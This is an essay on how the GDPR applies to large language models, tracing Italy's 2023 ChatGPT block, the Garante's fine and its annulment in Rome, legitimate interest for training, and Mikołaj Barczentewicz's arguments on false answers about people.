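# Mikołaj Barczentewicz on the GDPR and large language models after Italy's ChatGPT ban

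## The Italian ChatGPT block and the GDPR rules it tested

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. Some privacy activists read it so strictly that nobody could lawfully build or offer a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in Europe. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz argues that those readings are wrong and that EU law supports a more flexible one, like the reading courts gave to search engines. The dispute became practical in March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there for four weeks.

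Barczentewicz is an associate professor of law at the University of Surrey and a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre based in Portland, Oregon. His own biography also lists an Oxford doctorate on constitutional change and experience as a professional programmer. In *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (2024), he reported on a consultation held on 5 November 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. One suggestion there was to keep personal data out of AI at every stage, which he called "tantamount to a prohibition, at least of LLMs". In a later text, *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, he rejects the argument that false answers about people make the models illegal. Both texts appeared on the blog Truth on the Market and address questions that the Italian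 case had raised, though neither discusses the case itself.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is privately funded. Its *About Us* page names "industry partners" among its supporters and says that it takes no government grants and does no contract research. ICLE does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, found some in tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, and in 2022 the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $125,000 and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, gave $100,000. InfluenceWatch lists ICLE's legal name as International Policy Network US. Google's 2025 list of the groups its US policy team funds most heavily includes an "International Policy Network (IPN)", which is probably ICLE, since the London body of that name closed in 2011. The list also includes the digital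 rights group Access Now and the American Civil Liberties Union, so being on it is weak evidence of a shared position. Barczentewicz has also consulted for companies with an interest in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, according to his Lawfare contributor page.

### Where a language model meets personal data

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numerical values, called weights, until the predictions improve. Much of that text is about people. OpenAI told the Garante that it used public internet pages, material licensed from other companies, and contributions from users and from trainers it had engaged. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that about 99 percent of the main training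 data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The company said it left out sites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web, and ran software to strip personal details from the smaller datasets it used for later refinement. Such filters reduce the personal data but do not remove all of it, and many of the people concerned have never opened an OpenAI account.

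ChatGPT also receives personal data through prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. A user may paste in a CV, a colleague's email or a doctor's letter, and OpenAI processes whatever it contains. In early 2023 OpenAI used chats to develop its models, so a prompt could later become training text.

Answers are harder to classify. A personal detail in an answer may only repeat what the user typed. It may also be a plausible guess. In Barczentewicz's example, a model takes a "John Smith" to be male and infers his birth year from the seniority of his job title. But models also produce facts about people that nothing in the prompt implied. This happens mostly with public figures, whose details recur so often in the training text that the model's weights come to represent them. Researchers call this memorisation. Barczentewicz reports getting such answers about himself, and supposes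 this is because he appears often on the internet.

Participants in the EDPB's consultation disagreed about whether a trained model stores personal data. If it does, keeping or sharing the model may count as processing; otherwise, the law applies to training and using the model but not to the file of weights itself. Barczentewicz objected to deciding the matter based on a few outliers in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. He treated storage as a separate legal question that the technical facts do not settle.

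### The rules in outline

Personal data under the GDPR means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information can be public or false, so an old newspaper report of a trial and a chatbot's invented conviction can both fall under the law. Processing covers almost anything done with data, from collecting it to deleting it. The person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and is responsible for complying with the law. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even free of charge.

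A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6. National Law Review (2023) sets them out as they apply to training AI models: consent, necessity for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing necessary for a lawful interest unless the person's own interests or rights override it. It is the main candidate for training on web text, because consent is hard to imagine when no developer can ask everyone the web mentions, and a contract can cover only people who have signed up. Article 9 also forbids processing special category data, such as data on health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless a further exception applies, such as explicit consent. A large crawl of the web will pick up such data whether or not the developer wants them.

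The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) also requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase what is false. CEDPO's *Generative AI* (2023), a paper from a European confederation of data protection professionals, applied this principle to ChatGPT and concluded that the data behind it inherently contain numerous inaccuracies. Whether those inaccuracies breach the principle depends on which steps are reasonable for a developer. People also have rights as data subjects to see the data about them, have errors corrected, obtain erasure in some circumstances, and object when the controller relies on legitimate interest. Under Article 5(2), controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply, a duty of accountability that became important in the Italian case. The heaviest fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue,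 whichever is higher, as Fortune (2023) noted when the block began.

### The block and the return of the service

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paid subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library, fixed it the same day and notified 440 affected users in Italy, according to Chiara. Press reports of the leak led the Garante to open an inquiry, which soon went well beyond the leak.

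The urgent order of 30 March provisionally restricted OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy. The order rested on four suspected failings, according to the final decision in the case, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data. It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. Some of what ChatGPT produced about people did not match the facts, which made the processing inaccurate. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms of service set a minimum age of 13, so children might receive answers unsuited to their development. Privacy World (2023) listed the corresponding provisions as Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR.

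OpenAI said it believed it complied with the law, but disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy the next day. Fortune noted that the order did not make clear whether ChatGPT also had to stop giving out information about Italians. Blocking users in Italy did not remove Italian names from the training text or prevent answers that mentioned Italians to users elsewhere. A regulator enforcing the order literally would have had to demand much more than a regional block.

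On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining ChatGPT's training to users and non-users, and show it to new users before they registered. It had to give people in Italy a way to object to the use of their data for training. It also had to offer to correct false statements about people or, where correction was technically impossible, erase them. Finally, it had to add an age gate immediately, produce a plan by 31 May for real age verification, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

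The condition on legal basis matters most for the later debate. The Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. Within two weeks of the block, the regulator that had gone furthest against ChatGPT was treating legitimate interest as a possible basis for at least part of the training. It also allowed that a model might be impossible to correct. Both positions conflict with the view that language models are unlawful as such, though the Garante had made no final finding and reserved the right to intervene again.

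OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then, and the service returned that day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI named legitimate interest as its basis for training and asked new users for a date of birth. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to handle corrections, and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through the form.

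Two of the conditions caused trouble for months. OpenAI met its deadline for the media campaign through notices in two dailies and a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and later judged OpenAI's further plans unlikely to reach the public. OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, for age verification, and Yoti's methods included estimating a user's age from a selfie.

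### The fine and what it left undecided

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November. It fined the company €15 million, or 1.58 percent of its worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered a six-month public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to Chiara, the Garante found that OpenAI had reported the leak only to the Irish authority, when it should have told every national authority whose residents the leak affected. OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English and contained no information for users or non-users about the processing of personal data to train the models. The company had also launched ChatGPT without any age verification and had not carried out the campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023.

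The Garante held that OpenAI could not show it had identified any legal basis for training ChatGPT before the service went public on 30 November 2022. The company's impact assessment, a document in which a controller examines the risks of its processing, was dated 19 May 2023, and its first draft 24 February 2023. This was a failure of accountability, which a developer could have avoided by writing down its reasons before launch, even if it trained on the same data. Many summaries suggested a broader finding. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), for example, described the violation as training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis".

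The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training once OpenAI had chosen it as its legal basis. By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" a company with its main establishment in one EU country answers for its cross-border processing chiefly to that country's authority. The Garante therefore sent the question to the Irish authority. It also referred the accuracy allegation, because it regarded any breach of that principle as still continuing when Ireland took over. This meant that the Garante did not rule on the two allegations that could have threatened language models in general, and it fined OpenAI for matters the company could largely have fixed with better notices, records and age checks.

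### The judgment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision entirely. It accepted the first ground, that the Garante had lost the power to decide, and did not examine the rest.

The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its proceedings but before it fined OpenAI. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that day, and that only continuing breaches had to go to Ireland. The GDPR does not expressly provide for such a change mid-case, so the judge turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, a company that sets up its main EU establishment while proceedings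 are pending benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante relied on a passage in which the EDPB said the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge took "mainly" to imply that it could arise with completed ones too. The judge added that competence should not depend on first classifying each breach, and noted that other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

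The full grounds of the ruling, available from 28 May according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, show that the judge did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The judge also did not annul the 2023 emergency order, issued when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, and described the opening of the 2024 proceedings as legitimate. The grounds therefore do not support the account in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which said the day after the ruling that it overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

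Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the Rome court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive. They argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that had ended before any Irish establishment existed. As a result, there may now be no authority that can act on breaches from the launch period. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened an office in one member state and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would fail under the Rome court's reasoning.

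Their criticism is strongest on Ireland's powers, where the judgment adds little to the EDPB's statement that the case continues there. It is less convincing where they fault the court for ignoring the difference between completed and continuing breaches, since the judge gave several reasons for refusing to make competence depend on it. But those reasons rely heavily on an opinion that the court itself classed as soft law, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the European Union may need to settle the point.

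## Whether training on web text has a legal basis

In April 2023 the Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' data. For text scraped from the web, consent is most probably unavailable under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), because no developer can ask everyone the pages mention. Posting something on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, which websites use to ask crawlers to stay away.

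Even a developer that could reach everyone would face two further problems with consent. Consent must relate to a distinct purpose, as Florence G'sell pointed out in the Network Law Review in September 2025, while the uses of a general-purpose model keep changing. People can also withdraw consent, and Barczentewicz notes in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* (May 2025) that developers cannot yet remove one person's data from a trained model, and that deleting the whole model for one withdrawal would be vastly disproportionate. He concludes that requiring consent would be a de facto ban.

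### The legitimate interest test

To rely on legitimate interest, a developer must meet three conditions. Suppose a local newspaper's open website reports that a named councillor missed two budget votes while being treated for an illness, and a developer's crawler copies the page into a chatbot's training data.

The developer first needs a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users qualifies, since the EDPB gives it as an example.

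The processing must then be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. A chatbot that answers questions about local politics plausibly needs local news. The developer would find it harder to show that the chatbot needs a councillor's name next to a diagnosis, because the developer could replace the name with a placeholder or collect fewer pages. The EDPB suggests both approaches, as well as synthetic data, but accepts that the GDPR does not prohibit training on large volumes of data.

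Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the councillor's interests and rights. The councillor holds public office, voters have reason to ask about missed votes, and anyone can read the page. But the information is about health, a journalist published it, and it is hard to delete from a model after training. The balance also depends on what the councillor can reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, people can expect scraping on an open platform that warns them of it, but not on one that blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards beyond those already legally required, such as measures to limit memorisation, and with enough of these, using the newspaper page might pass the balancing test.

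Article 9 would still be an obstacle, because an illness is special category data and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions to the ban on processing such data. Explicit consent is as impractical here as ordinary consent, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. The remaining exception, for data the person has "manifestly made public", would apply if the councillor had announced the illness in a speech, but not if a reporter had heard of it from a colleague. According to the law firm Philip Lee's summary of an earlier EDPB report, the controller must establish that the person meant to publish the information and did so by a clear affirmative action. The EDPB acknowledged in the same report that nobody could realistically check this case by case in a large web scrape. Article 9 is therefore a greater obstacle to training on web text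 than Article 6, because a developer can pass the balancing test and still have no exception for the sensitive data it collected.

### Barczentewicz's argument from the Charter

At the EDPB's consultation in November 2024, Barczentewicz argued that the balance must include freedom of expression and information as well as privacy and profit. These freedoms, like privacy and data protection, are rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. He relied on Article 52(1) of the Charter, which requires any limit on these rights to be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. In his view, a reading of the GDPR that kept language models out of Europe would restrict what Europeans can find out and say, so it would have to meet those conditions. Developers should therefore be able to invoke their users' interest in information alongside their own commercial interest.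 Barczentewicz expects AI tools to become even more important to Europeans than search engines, and considers any reading of the GDPR that ignores this incompatible with the Charter.

This is a good argument about which interests regulators should consider, but it does not settle how much each should count. Article 52(1) protects the councillor's privacy as much as the chatbot user's access to information. Users have a strong interest in a capable chatbot but a weak one in its having information about a particular person's illness, so Barczentewicz's case is more persuasive if regulators assess the training data as a whole than if they assess each person's data separately.

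Some participants had suggested that a company able to ask its own users for consent must do so. Barczentewicz replied that Article 6 does not rank consent above the other legal bases. He added that it would be odd to require a platform to get consent when it could easily inform people and handle their objections, while letting a developer with no relationship to them rely on legitimate interest. In 2025 he called the argument part of a bait-and-switch strategy to establish a consent rule for platforms' own data and then extend it to everyone else's.

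Article 6 supports Barczentewicz on the ranking of legal bases. But a company's ability to ask users for consent could still matter at the necessity stage, because asking might count as a less intrusive method. Whether it would be equally effective depends on how many users would agree. Barczentewicz suspects the position is strategic because it seems inconsistent, but someone could hold it sincerely if, like G'sell, they think sign-up is the only point at which developers can realistically obtain consent.

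### Objecting before or after training

Under Article 21 GDPR, people may object "at any time" to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. At the November event, industry representatives wanted people to opt out before training, because retraining a model after each objection would be disproportionately expensive. Privacy advocates answered that Article 21 gives a right to object once processing has begun, and that requiring people to object earlier would defeat its purpose. Civil society groups added that companies that profit from AI should pay for respecting people's rights.

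In 2025, Meta planned to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts and let both users and non-users opt out beforehand without giving reasons. Barczentewicz thought this went beyond what Article 21 requires. He considered it proportionate to read the law as requiring only an early, unconditional opt-out, even if Meta never deleted a trained model. He thought a stricter reading of the duty to "no longer process" the data would ban the technology.

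The words "at any time" in Article 21 allow for an early opt-out, but not for a deadline after which the right disappears. The councillor may learn of the scraping only when a chatbot mentions the illness, too late to use an opt-out that closed a year earlier. It is less clear what the developer must do about a late objection. That depends partly on whether the finished model contains personal data, and partly on whether the cost of retraining counts as a compelling ground. The EDPB lists a "discretionary and prior right to object" among the extra safeguards a developer may offer, which suggests that it supplements Article 21 rather than replaces it.

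### What the search engine judgments decided

Barczentewicz's main precedent is *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales*, a 2014 CJEU judgment under the directive that preceded the GDPR. A Spanish man wanted Google to stop showing certain newspaper pages to people who searched for his name. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, advising the Court before it ruled, identified three legitimate interests of a search engine: making information easier to find, spreading it more effectively, and supporting services such as keyword advertising. He tied them to freedom of information, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Barczentewicz wants regulators to apply this reasoning to AI.

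Jääskinen offered this argument as a fallback. His main conclusion was that a search engine provider is generally not the controller of personal data on other people's pages, because it knows only that such pages are statistically likely to contain some. He reasoned that if the provider were the controller, a single page revealing someone's religion or health could make the whole service illegal, a result he called "absurd".

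The Court disagreed and held that Google is a controller because it decides why and how it processes the data. It accepted that legitimate interest could cover a search engine's work, but held that Google's economic interest alone could not justify such a serious interference with privacy. It therefore also weighed internet users' interest in finding the information, as Barczentewicz asks regulators to do today. The result was less favourable to him, because the Court held that the person's rights override both interests "as a rule", although the balance can change if, for instance, the person plays a role in public life.

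That rule concerned requests to remove links from search results for a person's name. The Court did not tell Google to stop crawling the web or to get permission first. The judgment therefore supports large-scale collection on the basis of legitimate interest, but it does little to help a developer that wants to keep showing information about a private person who objects.

Jääskinen's worry about sensitive data remained until the CJEU (2019) decided *GC and Others*, a case brought by four people after Google refused their requests to remove links. One link led to a satirical video about a local politician's alleged affair, and others to reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google argued for an exemption from the ban on processing special category data, but the Court refused because the ban applies to every controller. However, it reasoned that a search engine is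 responsible for linking to a page, not for the page itself, and must comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the ban applies when someone asks for a link to be removed. The operator must then decide whether the link is strictly necessary to protect users' freedom of information.

The Court thus avoided the result Jääskinen had feared without adopting his view of who is a controller. It also found it "scarcely conceivable" that a search engine would seek people's express consent before indexing pages about them. But the ruling left unclear which exception Google was using for sensitive data. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) observed that nobody had ever established this. The ruling shows that the Court will adapt Article 9 to a technology that could not otherwise operate, but its explanation is closely tied to how search engines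 work, which makes it harder to extend to AI.

### Where a model differs from a search engine

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, has endorsed the objection that search engine case law does not directly apply to generative AI. According to *What are the misconceptions about artificial intelligence according to the AEPD?*, a summary by the law firm LetsLaw, the AEPD was commenting on a list of misconceptions that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had published after a consultation. The objection therefore began with a regulator outside the EU. It holds that a model creates additional risks because it composes new text rather than retrieving existing content, and that the ways people can exercise their rights are established for search engines but underdeveloped for generative AI.

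The first difference matters more for answers than for training. Both technologies begin with a crawler that copies pages whether or not they contain personal data. But a search result leads the user to the newspaper's own page, with its date and context, while a chatbot may mention the councillor's illness without either.

The second difference weakens the analogy more, because *GC and Others* depends on Google being able to respond effectively to a request by removing a link. A developer can delete the page from its training data and block answers about the councillor's illness, but cannot reliably remove what a trained model has memorised. The analogy still works reasonably well if blocking the answers is enough, but it fails if the law requires removal from the model itself.

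### The EDPB's opinion and the Cologne ruling

On 17 December 2024, six weeks after the consultation, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. In it, the EDPB (2024) confirmed that the GDPR sets no hierarchy between legal bases, as Barczentewicz had argued, and set out how authorities should assess legitimate interest for developing and using models. It did not approve any particular model. Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) reported privacy advocates' argument that systems such as OpenAI's GPT series were too general to pass that assessment, since their developers had no specific use in mind. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines are more accommodating on this point. Under them, a developer that has not yet settled on a use should describe the aim of the model's development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

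The opinion also dealt with models that developers had trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data and its developer goes on to use it, authorities must assess case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should first check, to an appropriate degree, whether it was trained lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not by itself make its later operation unlawful. Authorities can still punish the original breach, and in serious cases may order the deletion of the training data or the model.

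In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta's AI training plan. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group, had asked the court to stop the plan, apparently arguing that Meta needed users' consent. The court refused. Freshfields (2025) reports that it found all three conditions of legitimate interest met. On the first condition, the court accepted that a commercial interest can qualify, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. It found that Meta's purpose, a conversational assistant with certain functions, was specific enough, and that it was real rather than speculative because training was about to begin.

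The ruling is the clearest judicial support for Barczentewicz's view that a company may rely on legitimate interest even where it could ask its own users. But the court applied the standards for injunction proceedings, and the case concerned public posts on Meta's own services. Meta could notify its users and give them an objection form. A developer that scrapes the open web has no such relationship with most of the people whose data it collects, although Barczentewicz points out that Facebook posts also mention people who have never used Facebook.

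The data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, reportedly questioned whether people who had posted before Meta's announcement could have expected their words to train AI. Barczentewicz replied that this reasoning would rule out nearly all training, and would also have ruled out search engines in 1998. He noted that the authority in Baden-Württemberg considered reuse of published data foreseeable. The EDPB has since taken the middle position that people may be aware that others reuse what they publish, but cannot always expect it for every purpose and every kind of data. Hamburg decided not to use the GDPR's urgency procedure against Meta. Much now depends on the Irish authority, which supervises many of the large American developers. In April 2026, one of its commissioners said that it can review whether they apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing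 test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

### The 2026 guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB adopted a draft of its web scraping guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape other people's websites to train generative AI, or that reuse data someone else has scraped. They don't cover a company's use of its own users' data, which was the issue in the Cologne case.

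The EDPB gives one example of a text model for which the balancing test "may generally be considered as met". In that example, the developer uses only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and problematic output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no protection against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. Most web-scale training falls between these two examples. The councillor's page falls outside the favourable example because a journalist published the information, though training on it could still pass the balancing test on the facts of the case.

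For sensitive data, the draft accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant to AI training. The developer must show that its processing is similar to a search engine's in relevant ways, that it collects sensitive data only incidentally and unintentionally, and that it cannot readily tell how much sensitive data the scrape contains. It must also do what is within its powers to prevent that data from spreading. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption from Article 9.

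The required measures go well beyond what the Court asked of Google. The developer must filter out sensitive data before collection and delete any that remain as soon as it identifies them. It must also filter the model's answers, keep monitoring them, and test whether people can extract sensitive data from the model. In the councillor's case, the developer would not have broken the law if its crawler had copied the newspaper page despite reasonable precautions. But once the developer noticed the illness in its data, it would have had to delete that information without waiting for the councillor to complain. The EDPB uses the Court's phrase about responsibilities, powers and capabilities, but applies it to duties that begin before anyone makes a request.

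In its draft, the EDPB comes close to Barczentewicz's position on the legal basis. It treats legitimate interest as usable and consent as impractical, and it accepts that some personal and even sensitive data will get through a developer's filters. Barczentewicz had called robust safeguards essential but objected to any demand for perfect removal. They differ more over the Charter. The EDPB mentions freedom of expression only because scraping may discourage people from speaking openly online. It does not mention model users' freedom of information, which is central to Barczentewicz's argument and which the Court weighed in both search engine cases.

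## Whether false answers about people make language models illegal

A developer may have a valid legal basis for copying the newspaper page about the councillor and still offer a chatbot that tells users the councillor missed the votes because of a fraud inquiry. That is a problem of accuracy. In an essay on hallucinations, the usual name for false statements that a model makes up, Barczentewicz reconstructs an argument that he attributes to some privacy activists:

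1. Users can prompt language models to produce inaccurate statements about identifiable people.
2. At least some of these statements breach the GDPR's accuracy principle.
3. Providers could lawfully offer language models in the EU only by making such statements technically impossible.
4. Nobody can currently do that.
5. Language models are therefore illegal under the GDPR.

Barczentewicz accepts the first step with qualifications, and agrees that a false answer could conceivably breach the GDPR. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which claims that a breach in some cases justifies forbidding the whole product. A newspaper that libels someone breaks the law, but that does not make newspapers illegal. The third step works only if accuracy is an absolute duty.

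### Where a false answer comes from

A language model can produce a personal detail that is not stored in its weights. In Barczentewicz's "John Smith" example, the model would generate details just as readily about a John Smith who never existed. He therefore argues that extracting personal data from a model does not prove that it contains any, though he makes an exception for people whose details it has memorised.

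The distinction is sound, but a guess can still harm a real person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons. These details may have come from training text or from chance, but either way, people in Trondheim would have recognised him.

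In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Per Meyerdierks and Jansen ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They think it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The Holmen answer read like a news summary, so it would count as personal data on that test.

Research on memorisation supports Barczentewicz's exception. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote each one as a sentence in several wordings. The test replaces the true value, such as a person's occupation, with false ones and compares the probabilities the model gives each version. If the true value ranks first, the test counts the fact as learned. Staufer also subtracts the effect of similar names on the score, which helps separate memorised facts from guesses of the John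 Smith kind. Across 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion weights, memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with model size.

The result on model size fits less well with Barczentewicz's suggestion in 2024 that such cases might be rare enough to count as incidental. If larger models memorise more, such cases may become more common as developers build them. He also said in 2024 that he knew of no comprehensive way to find the personal data a model can produce. Staufer's method does not provide one, because its user must know the person and the facts in advance. It could help a developer answer one person's request, but not count everyone whose details a model has memorised.

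### Whether the model itself contains personal data

In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg concluded that language models store no personal data. A model splits text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and learns how they relate to one another. The authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a model handles as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority argued that, unlike an IP address or an exam script, neither the fragments nor their relations point to a particular person. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the authority doubted that this proved that models store personal data, since such attacks take expertise and money and may be illegal in Germany.

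On this view, the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself. People can still demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's reasoning is weakest for well-known people. A user can get a prime minister's birthplace from a chatbot without an attack, and splitting the name into fragments does not prevent this.

Five months later, the EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that encoded information can relate to a person even if the link is not apparent. This includes inaccurate data that a model infers statistically. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training text directly from the model, or obtain such data, even by accident, by querying it. The likelihood must be insignificant "for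 any data subject", and authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology.

Those last words conflict with Barczentewicz's article about the consultation, in which he objected to relying on outliers. A participant had mentioned a journalist who covered criminal cases and was later associated with crime by a model. Barczentewicz wrote that if a tiny number of such cases were enough for the GDPR to apply, the law would cover almost everything, and "the law of everything risks being the law of nothing." Under the EDPB's test, a few such cases can be enough. A general chatbot that readily answers questions about politicians and footballers is unlikely to pass.

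The law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed a middle position, that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they recur often in its training data, and that these are retrieved through the prompt. This position fits Staufer's results better than Hamburg's view does.

However, a model is not unlawful just because it contains personal data. The developer must instead comply with the GDPR. The dispute over storage therefore has little bearing on the five-step argument. It matters more for remedies, because under Hamburg's view a developer only has to deal with the false answer, while under the EDPB's view a person may also have a claim concerning the weights.

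### How much accuracy the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and requires every reasonable step to be taken against false data. Barczentewicz argues that the accuracy requirement cannot be absolute, though it could be read that way on its own, because even the rights to privacy and data protection are not absolute. In his view, a provider breaches the principle if it fails to take proportionate steps that are reasonably within its powers and capabilities, which is close to the standard the CJEU applied to search engines.

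The Holmen complaint gives this reading some unexpected support. In it, noyb cites both parts of the provision but argues that OpenAI broke the law by failing to take "every reasonable step" to ensure accuracy. Noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also requests a temporary limit on processing Holmen's data and suggests a fine. It does not ask for a ban on the model, which the third step of the argument would require.

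Barczentewicz lists the standard practices of large American and European companies as examples of what developers can reasonably do. These companies automatically remove personal data from training text, use synthetic data, and choose training methods that make a model less likely to memorise particular passages. After the main training, they train models to refuse questions about people who are not public figures. They also filter prompts and answers, collect users' feedback, document their procedures and train their staff.

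This is good evidence of effort, but most of these measures keep personal data out of a model or stop an answer from reaching the user, and do little to make statements about people true. Barczentewicz notes that limiting the sources of training data may conflict with accuracy. A measure can also be common in an industry without being sufficient. He accepts that the legal question is whether developers strike the right balance, and his answer depends on how valuable language models are.

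### A creative tool or a source of information

Barczentewicz describes two ways to think about the value of language models. One treats a model as a creative tool whose randomness is useful because it surprises people and helps them express themselves. Its answers would resemble caricature or opinion, which people do not judge as true or false, so the accuracy principle might not apply to them directly. But if creativity is the main benefit, stricter limits could be proportionate, since a model does not need reliable information about a councillor to help with a poem. Developers might have to exclude websites that are hard to anonymise, or make their models show warnings and refuse questions more often.

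In the other view, a model is a means of access to information, like a search engine. Restrictions would then harm the public more, and Barczentewicz thinks even limits that might suit a creative tool would probably be disproportionate. He prefers this view because it matches how people use chatbots and where developers are taking them. He calls his attitude cautious optimism and thinks regulators should give weight to benefits the technology has not yet delivered, as would have been wise with search engines in 1998.

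The second picture has become more plausible since he wrote. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reported in August that the European Commission had classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This makes it harder to describe ChatGPT as mainly a creative tool, though it does not decide how the GDPR applies.

People's use of language models to look up facts also strengthens the case for accuracy. An invented murder conviction does more damage in a service that people consult for facts than in one they use to write stories. Developers cannot cite the public's need for information to oppose restrictions and then point to a disclaimer when the information is false. Barczentewicz partly acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with 1998, which is that the CJEU ruled on search engines in 2014, when the technology was mature.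 The judges could see what a search engine did and how removing a link would work, while regulators of language models have to estimate how far accuracy will improve.

### The critics' strongest case

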